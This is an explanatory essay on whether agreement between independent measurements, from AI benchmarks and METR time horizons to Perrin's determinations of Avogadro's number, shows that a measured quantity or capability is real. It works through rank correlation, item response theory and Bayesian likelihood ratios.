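# Agreement between independent measurements as evidence that an AI capability is real

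## What is measured and what "real" means here

Natural scientists often accept a quantity as real once several unrelated ways of measuring it give the same value. The physicist Jean Perrin defended the reality of molecules on these grounds. Measuring one quantity by several methods that rest on different assumptions is called multiple determination, and inferring from their agreement that the quantity is real is called a robustness argument.

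The same form of argument appears in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI). Many groups now build tests for AI systems, and sometimes the results agree, as when the same system scores highest on several tests or two sets of tasks show the same pace of improvement. For this agreement to show that the tests have picked up an ability the systems possess, the tests must be independent, meaning that their likely errors have different causes. An error shared by several tests would make them agree whether or not they were right. The strength of the argument also depends on what the tests measure and on what "real" means, since people use the word here for at least four different claims.

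### Benchmarks, scores and rankings

Most of the systems in question are large language models. These are neural networks that companies train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. A task suite contains pieces of work instead of questions. The model receives instructions and a computer to work on, and a program checks the result. A leaderboard is a public table of scores, and the order in which it lists the models is a model ranking.

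A score is the number an instrument returns, which is different from the measurand, the quantity somebody wanted to know. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scored on a particular mathematics benchmark. The score and the ability can differ when, for example, a model has seen the questions during training or the answer key contains mistakes. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, therefore treat every benchmark result as an inference. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of a capability already has some theory, usually unstated, of what being capable at the task means.

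A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, such as the rankings of five models on two tests. It ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).

| Model | Score, test 1 | Rank | Score, test 2 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 41 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 84 | 2 | 47 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 52 | 5 | 15 | 4 | 1 |

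The squared differences add up to 4. For n models without ties, Spearman's coefficient is ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of models. Five models make ten pairs, and the two tests order eight of them the same way and two of them (A and B, D and E) oppositely, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The same data give 0.8 or 0.6 depending on the formula, so a reader who compares a ρ from one study with a τ from another will see a disagreement that isn't there. With only five models, high agreement can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, eight have a ρ of at least 0.8 with the order on test 1, so a random ranking would do as well one time in fifteen.

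### Latent factors and item response theory

A ranking doesn't explain why the models are in that order. Researchers can try to explain it with a latent factor, an unobserved variable they infer from how scores on several tests rise and fall together.

The usual technique is factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests across many models and looks for a small number of hidden variables that would produce them. Kearns writes this as x = Lf + e, where x is the list of one model's scores, f its values on the hidden factors, e the error, and L a table of loadings, which show how strongly each test is tied to each factor. For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, a single factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduces them exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Almost any three positive correlations have such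 a solution, so it takes at least a fourth test to show that one factor is not enough. In an exploratory analysis the data determine all the loadings, while in a confirmatory one the researcher sets some of them to zero beforehand, based on a hypothesis about which tests belong to which ability. Burnell and colleagues (2023), whose work Kearns summarises, ran an exploratory analysis on 29 language models and 34 tasks, settled on three factors, and labelled them language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The calculation supplied only the loadings, and the researchers chose the labels by interpreting which tasks load on which factor.

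Item response theory does something similar one level down, with single questions in place of whole tests. It is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Psychologists developed it for people; in AI evaluation the language models sit the exam. The simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model, appears in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) as

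P = σ(θ − b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where P is the probability of a right answer, θ the ability of the model and b the difficulty of the question. Let a model have ability 1.5 and a question difficulty 0.5. The difference is 1, and P = 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. On a question of difficulty 2.5 the same model has a chance of 0.27, and where difficulty equals ability the chance is one half. Nobody knows θ or b in advance. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best account for the observed pattern of answers.

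Two refinements are common. One multiplies the difference θ − b by a discrimination parameter, which is large for questions that sharply separate strong models from weak ones. The other adds a floor for lucky guesses. With four options and a floor of 0.25, the 0.73 chance of a correct answer becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 0.80.

This scale improves on a plain percentage by not counting every question equally. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy gives the same weight to a question that nearly every model gets right as to one that divides them. However, estimates of difficulty can be much rougher for AI tests than for human ones, because human testing programmes can calibrate their questions on large samples of people, while AI evaluators have only tens or hundreds of distinct models. The scale also has no natural zero,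 since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Any index of this kind therefore needs a convention to fix its numbers. For example, Epoch AI, a research group, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on its Capabilities Index.

### Time horizons

The third quantity, after rankings and latent factors, is the time horizon, which has an easily understood unit. It is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The researchers paid skilled professionals to do timed software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated each model's horizon from a logistic curve of its success against human time. Identifying which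 of four files is a shell script, at the short end of the suite, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The method closely resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes humans rather than on the AI results.

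A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take a person. The model typically finishes the tasks it completes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon largely reflects the mix of tasks, not an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

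The numbers have since risen a lot. METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came with a suite that includes far longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about one work week.

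### Four claims under one word

Somebody who calls a capability real, and points to agreement between tests, may be making any of these claims:

1. The order claim: different tests put the models in the same order.
2. The size claim: the differences between models keep their size from test to test, so that a gap which is large on one is large on another.
3. The common-cause claim: a single property of the models lies behind their scores on all the tests.
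4. The prediction claim: the quantity predicts how models perform outside the tests, at work that nobody designed as a test.

Evidence for one of them can leave the next wide open, and the later sections state which claim is at stake.

A high rank correlation is evidence only for the order claim. Stretching or squeezing a test's scale does not change ρ or τ as long as the order stays the same. If a third test gave models A to E scores of 99, 98, 97, 30 and 10, its order would match test 1's perfectly, but the gap between C and D would be very different. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a similar result in image recognition. Popular models ranked largely the same on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny pictures, as on the much bigger ImageNet, but accuracy figures did not carry over even between similar datasets. The essay does not extend the finding about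 rankings to language models. Their benchmarks often pool many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the leaders.

A claim about the size of a gain needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains, and a familiar unit does not guarantee one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) applies item response theory to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, and allows the relation between that difficulty and human time to be nonlinear. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily outside that range. So going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

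Ratios between horizons can nevertheless be steadier than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, which is the calendar time in which the horizon of the best models doubles, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is partly because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the ratios between them, so the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time. A claim about the doubling time may therefore be well supported even when a claim that a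 particular model has a two-hour horizon is not.

The common-cause claim goes beyond whether numbers match and concerns why scores rise and fall together. A single ability is one possible explanation among several. Newer models tend to be larger, to have learned from more text and to have had more practice at exam questions, and any of these could raise all the scores at once. Kearns warns that the factors researchers extract from benchmark results often turn out to be proxies for model size. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, the factor labelled "comprehension" had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the network. If size fully explained this factor, the factor would still track something real, but it would be size rather than comprehension.

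Item response theory does not settle whether a capability is real, because its one-parameter formula assumes that each model has a single ability. Two models with similar overall performance may do well on different groups of questions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) allows for this by placing models and questions on a two-dimensional map, where the distance between a model and a question also affects the chance of a right answer. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), inferring a hidden capability from scores requires not only a good statistical fit but also a theory of what that capability is and how it relates to others, and test data that cover the behaviour the theory links to it.

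The prediction claim matters most to a company or a government, and it is partly separate from the question of causes. An average of unrelated skills can predict success at a job that needs the same mixture. A single cause may also explain every score but predict little outside the tests, if that cause is practice at tests. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than paid work because they are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check. Its November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the results of that task useful.

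Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, the horizons forecasters extrapolate from capability-index scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference may come from converting index scores into hours, so it doesn't cleanly measure how far METR's own results fail to carry over to such work. Even a 33-fold error would not change the models' ranking if it were the same for every model.

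## Perrin's thirteen determinations of Avogadro's number

Around 1900, chemists and physicists used atoms in their theories without agreeing that atoms existed. Chemists wrote formulas with them, and the kinetic theory of gases explained a gas's heat as the motion of its molecules. But nobody had observed a molecule, and critics such as the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Ernst Mach thought science could do without atoms. Thermodynamics used measurable quantities such as pressure and energy, and worked equally well if matter was continuous. According to Coko, in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, more evidence of the usual kind would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about whether physics should postulate unobservable things and what could confirm them.

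Jean Perrin, an experimental physicist in Paris, conceded in 1901 that the kinetic theory's success with gases proved little, since physicists had built the theory to explain gases. A number would be better evidence. If molecules exist, a fixed amount of any substance contains a definite number of them. Avogadro's number, N, is the number in one gram-molecule (now called a mole), which is 32 grams of oxygen or 18 grams of water. A water molecule therefore weighs 18/N grams.

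The kinetic theory supplied a rough value of Avogadro's number, N. The viscosity of a gas shows how far its molecules travel between collisions, and this gives their total surface, NπD², where D is the diameter of one molecule. The way the gas departs from the simple gas law under pressure gives their total volume, NπD³/6. The ratio of volume to surface gives D, and then N can be calculated. Perrin obtained 6.2 × 10²³ for argon. In *Atoms* (1916), the English edition of his 1913 book, he put the uncertainty at about 30% and admitted that the theory involved too many hypotheses to be fully convincing. Getting the same value by entirely independent methods would strengthen the theory considerably.

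### Counting grains at different heights

Perrin's methods used Brownian movement, the ceaseless irregular motion of microscopic grains in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown described in 1827. By 1888 the physicist Léon Gouy had ruled out vibration, convection currents and light as causes. When he cut the illumination a thousandfold, the grains moved as before. In 1908 Perrin began treating such grains as very large molecules. Air thins out with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Grains in water should thin out in the same way, but over a fraction of a millimetre instead of kilometres.

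To derive the law, suppose a vertical column of liquid contains n grains per unit volume, each a sphere of radius a and density Δ, in a liquid of density δ. Consider a horizontal slice of unit area and small thickness dh. Gravity, less the buoyancy of the liquid, pulls the grains in it down with a force

n × (4/3)πa³(Δ − δ)g × dh.

If the grains obey the gas law, they exert a pressure nRT/N, where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. There are more grains below the slice than above it, so the pressure is greater below, and the difference, −(RT/N) dn, pushes the grains up. In equilibrium the two forces are equal. Dividing both by n and adding up all the slices between a level with concentration n₀ and another at a height h above it gives

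ln(n₀/n) = (N/RT)(4/3)πa³(Δ − δ)gh.

An experimenter can measure everything in this equation except N. Applying the gas law to visible grains is the bold step, because it implies that a grain has the same average kinetic energy as a single molecule, even though Perrin's grains were about a billion times heavier than an oxygen molecule. Physicists call this principle the equipartition of energy.

The method also needs grains of equal size. Perrin made them from gamboge, a yellow plant resin that forms tiny spheres in water, and sorted them by repeated spinning in a centrifuge. In his most careful preparation, he started with a kilogram of gamboge and had a few tenths of a gram of usable grains after several months. Hundreds of moving grains are impossible to count under a microscope, so he blocked all of the view except a pinhole. He never saw more than five or six grains through it, and he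 recorded the number at regular intervals.

In *Mouvement brownien et grandeurs moléculaires*, Perrin (1909) reports counting 13,000 grains of radius 0.212 micrometres (µm). Their concentrations at heights of 5, 35, 65 and 95 µm above the bottom were in the ratio 100 : 47 : 22.6 : 12, falling by roughly half at each step, as the law requires. Perrin's *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909) states that the grains were 0.2067 g/cm³ denser than the water and that the temperature was 20 °C.

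The calculation goes as follows. Each grain has a volume of (4/3)π(0.212 × 10⁻⁶)³ = 3.99 × 10⁻²⁰ m³. Multiplying by 206.7 kg/m³ and by g gives its weight in water, 8.09 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons, and lifting it 90 µm takes 7.28 × 10⁻²¹ joules. RT is 2,437 joules per mole, and ln(100/12) is 2.12. Therefore

N = 2,437 × 2.12 / (7.28 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³.

Perrin's own figure from these data was 7.05 × 10²³, about 17% above the modern value of 6.022 × 10²³. The three steps taken separately give 7.6 × 10²³, 7.4 × 10²³ and 6.4 × 10²³, which shows how much the counts scatter. The result also depends on the cube of the radius, so a radius of 0.224 µm instead of 0.212 µm would bring it down to the modern value.

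Perrin then replaced gamboge with another resin, mastic, varied the volume of the grains fiftyfold, and used a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous as water. The grains were lighter than this mixture, so they collected at the top. A colleague repeated the counts at −9 °C and 60 °C. N stayed between 6.5 and 7.2 × 10²³ in all these experiments.

### How far a grain strays

Albert Einstein had proposed a different test in 1905, which required measuring only how far a Brownian grain is from its starting point after a time t. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the grain's speed, but a grain changes direction too often for anyone to follow its real path, and the speeds they reported implied a kinetic energy 100,000 times too small.

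Perrin gives a simplified derivation in *Atoms*. He assumes that each grain moves a distance x to the left or right in time t, with equal probability. Half the grains within x of an imaginary wall then cross it. If the concentrations on the two sides are n′ and n″, the net number crossing a unit area is x(n′ − n″)/2. By the ordinary law of diffusion, this number is also Dt(n′ − n″)/x, where D is the diffusion coefficient. Setting the two expressions equal gives x² = 2Dt.

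The value of D comes from the vertical column. A sphere that a force F pulls through a liquid of viscosity ζ drifts at a speed F/(6πaζ), by Stokes' law, so gravity carries nF/(6πaζ) grains down through each unit of area per second. Diffusion carries D times the concentration gradient back up, and the height law puts that gradient at nFN/RT. In equilibrium these flows cancel, which gives D = RT/(6πaζN). Substituting this in x² = 2Dt, with x² now the average over many grains, produces Einstein's formula:

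⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πaζN).

Perrin recorded 500 displacements of grains with a radius of 0.367 µm, each over 30 seconds. The mean square horizontal displacement was (7.84 µm)², half of which, 30.7 µm², is the mean square displacement along a single axis. At 20 °C, where water has a viscosity of 0.001 pascal-seconds, these measurements give an Avogadro's number of 6.9 × 10²³. Perrin reported 6.88 × 10²³ for his best series with these grains.

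Einstein's formula had failed its first serious test in 1908, when Victor Henri filmed Brownian grains in Paris and concluded that it did not fit their movement. Coko recounts that Perrin at first suspected the formula too, because he trusted his height experiments and thought Einstein had made an unjustified assumption. He changed his mind when his student Chaudesaigues tracked the grains whose radius was already known and obtained a value of N that matched the one from their heights. According to the Einstein Papers Project's *Brownian Motion*, Einstein wrote to Perrin in November 1909 that it was lucky for the subject that Perrin had taken it up.

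Perrin also tested Einstein's companion formula for rotation, which nobody had measured before. He grew resin spheres 13 µm across and tracked their rotation by the small flaws in some of them. With N at 6.9 × 10²³, the formula predicted a rotation of about 14 degrees in a minute. He measured 14.5 degrees, which corresponds to an N of 6.5 × 10²³.

The height and displacement methods are not fully independent, because both assume that grains obey the gas law and Perrin used some of the same grains for both. An error in the radius alone would still have made the results disagree, since N depends on the cube of the radius in the height method and on its first power in the displacement method. With the 0.367 µm grains, the two methods gave 6.82 and 6.88, which differ by less than 1%. Both values are 13 to 14% above the modern one, so their close agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy.

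### The thirteen values

Perrin closed his book with a table of thirteen determinations, several of them by other physicists. The last column here compares them with the modern value.

| Phenomenon | What it supplies | N (× 10²³) | Difference from 6.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | Surface and volume of the molecules | 6.2 | +3% |
| Brownian movement: height | Thinning of grains | 6.83 | +13% |
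| Brownian movement: displacement | Distance strayed | 6.88 | +14% |
| Brownian movement: rotation | Angle turned | 6.5 | +8% |
| Diffusion | Rate of spreading in a liquid | 6.9 | +15% |
| Critical opalescence | Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 | +25% |
| Blue of the sky | Light that air molecules scatter | 6.0 (?) | 0% |
| Black-body spectrum | Radiation from a hot enclosure | 6.4 | +6% |
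| Charged spheres in a gas | Charge on single particles | 6.8 | +13% |
| Radioactivity: charge | Charge of each alpha particle | 6.25 | +4% |
| Radioactivity: helium | Volume of helium produced | 6.4 | +6% |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | Rate at which radium decays | 7.1 | +18% |
| Radioactivity: energy | Heat that radium gives off | 6.0 | 0% |

The question mark is Perrin's. The highest value is 25% above the lowest, and the average, 6.6, is about 10% too high. Eleven of the thirteen values are above the modern one, so most of the errors were in the same direction. Perrin adopted 6.85, from his own best height and displacement series, rather than the average.

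The values agreed much less closely four years earlier. The corresponding table in Perrin's 1909 memoir gives ranges instead of single values for several phenomena, such as 3 to 15 for the sky and 4 to 9 for the diffusion of dissolved substances. It also has a row for the mobility of ions in water, with a range of 6 to 15, that is missing from the book. Better measurements explain much of the close agreement in 1913, but Perrin's choice of which rows to keep also contributed.

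The thirteen methods are also not fully separate. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted the alpha particles (charged helium atoms) that a gram of radium emits, and got 34 billion per second. Perrin's calculations from radium's helium, its decay and its heat all use that figure, and N is proportional to it in each. If the count had been 10% too high, all three values would have been too. The three rows on Brownian movement also share assumptions. The table still covers several unrelated parts of physics, but it provides less support than thirteen independent methods would.

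### What carried the argument

Perrin thought the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". He was combining two of the four claims that the word "real" can cover. The size claim is that the number stays the same across methods, and the common-cause claim is that it does so because all the methods depend on molecules. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the common-cause claim.

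Wesley Salmon justifies the inference to atoms by treating them as the common cause of the agreement. In a 1984 passage that Mayo (1996) quotes in *The Experimental Basis from Which to Test Hypotheses*, he argues that if there were no atoms or molecules, the experiments would be unrelated and their agreement would be an astonishing coincidence. Perrin's own conclusion was similar, but he also noticed a way around it. Thirteen equations contain N, so eliminating N leaves twelve that connect only observable things. One of them predicts how fast grains diffuse in water from the brightness of the yellow light in a furnace. A sceptic could accept all twelve and regard N as a conversion factor.

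Such a sceptic could accept Bas van Fraassen's reading. As Coko summarises it, van Fraassen holds that Perrin neither meant to prove that molecules exist nor did so, and that he gave a parameter of the kinetic theory an empirical grounding by connecting it to measurements that fix its value. This is hard to sustain as an account of Perrin's intentions. After the height experiments, Perrin wrote that the objective reality of molecules had become hard to deny, and he compared dropping them from the twelve equations to cutting the roots of a thriving plant. Alan Chalmers replied to van Fraassen in 2011 that a closer look at the historical details leads to different lessons. Coko cites Chalmers for one such detail, that the values from gases and from grains rest on different theoretical assumptions. The height experiments could therefore have contradicted the kinetic theory, whereas merely calibrating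 its constant could not have.

Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, answer the conversion-factor objection more directly. They argue that an experiment gives good reason to believe in an entity when it determines how many of them there are in a given amount of stuff. The helium route fits this criterion best. A gram of radium emits 34 billion alpha particles per second, or 1.07 × 10¹⁸ in a year, and each becomes a helium atom. A year's helium fills 0.039 cubic centimetres. A mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so it contains about 6.2 × 10²³ atoms. Rutherford and Geiger had registered the particles one at a time, as flashes on a screen or jerks of an electrometer needle, so it is hard to see N here as anything but a number of separate things.

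Chen and Hricko conclude that Perrin justified only a minimal belief in unobservable, discrete particles. In their view, he did not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory of Brownian movement, because he used both as tools for calculating N. Coko (2019) takes the opposite position in *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, describing the case as an exceptionally strong no-coincidence argument that supports the assumptions behind the measurements as well as the values. It would be odd for methods with different assumptions to arrive at the same number if those assumptions were badly wrong.

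The history favours Coko here. A single measurement cannot test its own assumptions, since even a false assumption will produce some value of N, but a second measurement can. If grains had only half the average energy of a molecule, the height method would have given twice the N of the gas method. If the shortfall had depended on grain size, N would have changed as Perrin moved from small grains to large ones. In the displacement experiments he varied the mass of the grains by a factor of more than 15,000, and N stayed near 7 × 10²³. This is good evidence for the equipartition of energy, at least for grains in a liquid, even though the calculation assumes it. It does not confirm everything physicists then believed about atoms, and Perrin himself remarked that atoms had ceased to be eternal and indivisible.

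Nancy Cartwright and Deborah Mayo disagree about how Perrin ruled out experimental artefacts, which are results that the apparatus or procedure creates. Cartwright thinks he inferred the most probable cause. In her view, any one of the phenomena would be enough to establish Avogadro's number if physicists were sure how atoms produced that phenomenon. They often weren't sure, but the agreement reassured them because thirteen separate artefacts were unlikely to all produce the same number. Mayo objects that Perrin had dealt with artefacts in the Brownian experiments before he drew on the other phenomena. She thinks he first used local tests to establish that the movement was random in the way the theory predicted, and made the case for molecules later.

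Perrin's procedures largely support Mayo. He guarded against bias and tested his results without relying on measurements of radium or the colour of the sky. To avoid choosing the larger, more visible grains, which would have raised N, he followed the first grain to appear in the centre of the field, then shifted the slide by 100 µm and did the same again. He also checked that the displacements followed a normal distribution. For 360 displacements, the ratio of the mean to the root mean square was 0.886, and the theoretical value was 0.894.

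Henri's film is a harder case for her. In *Atoms*, Perrin called Henri's method quite correct and said he did not know what error had spoiled the results. Much of his confidence in Einstein's formula came from the match between the displacement and height values, so agreement provided some of the support that local checks had not. But that agreement was between two experiments on the same kind of grain, and it did not depend on the other eleven rows. Coko lists Perrin's conclusive resolution of discordant results among the strengths of the case. That seems too generous for Henri's result, because Perrin had stronger evidence against it but never explained it.

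### Why the agreement was hard to dismiss

The theory predicted a value for N before Perrin looked through his microscope. It required N to be the same for every substance and phenomenon, and the study of gases had already placed it near 6 × 10²³. Other explanations of Brownian movement, such as electrical forces between the grains and the liquid, gave no reason to expect that figure.

The result could also have been very different. Perrin pointed out that before the height experiments, nobody could have ruled out that the grains would hardly thin out at all over a few micrometres, or that they would all end up at the bottom. Negligible thinning would have implied that N was zero, and all the grains settling at the bottom would have implied that it was infinite. The range of possible results was narrower for the displacement method, because Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski, who had developed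 a similar theory, had already concluded from rough observations that the movement was at most five times more or less active than predicted. This still left a 25-fold range for N, whereas the highest of the thirteen values is only 1.25 times the lowest.

The phenomena were so unrelated that it is hard to think of one mistake that would have shifted every value to the same number. A fault in Stokes' law would have affected the values from grains in Brownian motion and from charged particles in air, but not the value from the furnace spectrum. A wrong count of alpha particles would have affected the values from radium, but not those from the resin grains. The physicists also had little opportunity to adjust their results to each other's. Perrin noted that the calculation of N from radium's helium came only after he had finished and published his own research.

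One of the disagreements exposed a mistake in the theory. In his doctoral dissertation, Einstein had derived N from the way dissolved sugar makes water more viscous. Jacques Bancelin, who worked in Perrin's laboratory, measured the viscosity of emulsions and got results that did not fit Einstein's equation. Einstein asked a collaborator, Ludwig Hopf, to check the derivation, and Hopf found an error. Einstein obtained 6.56 × 10²³ from the corrected equation, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions*.

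## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Arguments like Perrin's have also supported things that do not exist. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with light and electron microscopes after preserving the cells in several ways, and biochemists purified it and tried to work out its function. Most biologists later concluded that it was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that the observations all depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples. A theory of robustness has to explain why agreement was good evidence for molecules and poor evidence for mesosomes.

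### Cables, microscopes and coincidences

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the argument its general form in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio et al., 2012). He compares a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to hold, with several methods that lead separately to the same conclusion, where one sound method is enough. If each of ten steps in a chain has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chain holds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. For example, three such methods that each fail one time in ten will all fail one time in a thousand.

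In Wimsatt's four-step procedure, researchers examine several independent ways of detecting or deriving something, look for results that stay the same across them, find out what the agreement depends on, and explain where it fails. He applies the procedure to the senses, experiments, mathematical models and psychological tests. The use in psychological testing bears directly on model rankings. Psychologists such as Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between different tests as a sign that the trait they were meant to measure is real.

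The formula pᵐ depends on the assumption of independence, and Wimsatt gives an example from his own field of experts misjudging it. Evolutionary biologists disagreed about group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Nearly all of a dozen mathematical models implied that it should hardly ever matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory and found that group selection could overpower individual selection. He reexamined the models and found five recurring unrealistic assumptions, each of which worked against group selection. Every model made at least three of them. The models' agreement had looked like strong evidence because they differed in many other ways.

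Ian Hacking made a version of this argument about microscopes in 1983. He said biologists can believe what they see when different kinds of microscope show the same structure, because the microscopes rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated processes produced the same illusion. This is a good argument against illusions that arise in the optics, but it doesn't rule out errors like mesosomes, where the fault was in the cells that biologists put under the microscopes.

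Some agreements are also more surprising than others. Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, uses this difference to distinguish robustness from consilience, a term from the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell. Researchers making a robustness argument look for agreement and try to collect many methods, whereas consilience is the unexpected agreement of a few lines of evidence. Whewell's example was Newton's law of gravitation, which explained Kepler's third law of planetary motion and then turned out to explain the other two, as well as the slow drift of the equinoxes.

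Castellani's example is early string theory. Between 1971 and 1973, three separate lines of calculation required space-time to have 26 dimensions, and physicists who had laughed at the first result began to take it seriously. The agreement was good evidence of what the theory required, but none of the calculations could show that the world has 26 dimensions. Agreement in AI evaluation is mostly the robustness kind, because someone who builds a second test of programming ability expects it to agree with the first.

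### A worked example

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how likely two methods would be to agree even if the quantity they measure were not real. Suppose the methods can each return one of 20 distinguishable values. If the quantity is real, they return the same value with probability 0.9. If it is not, a shared error gives them the same value with probability c. Otherwise, all 20 values are equally likely, and the methods agree by chance one time in 20. The probability of agreement if the quantity is not real is therefore c + (1 − c)/20.

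The likelihood ratio is the probability of the agreement if the quantity is real, divided by its probability if it is not:

LR = 0.9 / (c + (1 − c)/20).

By Bayes' theorem, the new odds that the quantity is real are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Without shared error, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18. With c = 0.3, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the ratio drops to about 2.7. The last column of the table shows how the agreement changes the confidence of someone who started at 20%.

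| Probability of shared error, c | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 20% |

More precise methods do not solve this problem. Going from 20 to 2,000 distinguishable values raises the ratio from 18 to 1,800 if there is no shared error, but only from 2.7 to 3.0 if c = 0.3. The ratio cannot exceed 0.9/c at any level of precision.

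Adding more methods may not help either. Suppose the quantity is not real, c is 0.3, and the two methods have agreed. The probability that a shared error caused their agreement is then 0.3/0.335, or about 90%, so a third method with the same weakness would also agree about 90% of the time. It would agree about as often if the quantity were real, so its agreement adds no evidence. If the quantity is not real, a third method without that weakness would agree only by chance, one time in 20. Its agreement would therefore multiply the ratio by 18, from 2.7 to 48.

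### Ruling out rival explanations

The third method in this example is useful because it rules out a rival explanation of the agreement so far. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* defines useful diversity in this way. A further method helps if the favoured explanation predicts the same result again, while a rival not yet ruled out predicts a different one.

His main example is Brownian movement. Robert Brown first saw it in pollen from one plant, *Clarkia pulchella*, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical, and he thought the shape might be the cause. Pollen from other plants moved in the same way, which ruled that out. To test whether the movement was a sign of life, Brown then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too.

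These experiments had almost everything in common. Brown used the same kind of apparatus and suspended all his particles in water, so many possible faults would have affected every trial. If methods had to be independent in general, the series would be weak evidence. On Schupbach's account, each experiment needed to differ from the earlier ones in only one respect, as long as a rival explanation that had not been ruled out depended on that difference. The same holds for AI tests. If the worry is that models saw the questions during training, adding one exam with newly written questions provides stronger evidence than ten multiple-choice exams in ten subjects.

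This approach is limited because researchers can only rule out rival explanations they have thought of. Castellani reports Richard Dawid's view that Perrin's case for atoms needed the further premise that an explanation nobody had conceived of was unlikely. The case of Wade's beetles shows that a shared assumption can go unnoticed for a long time.

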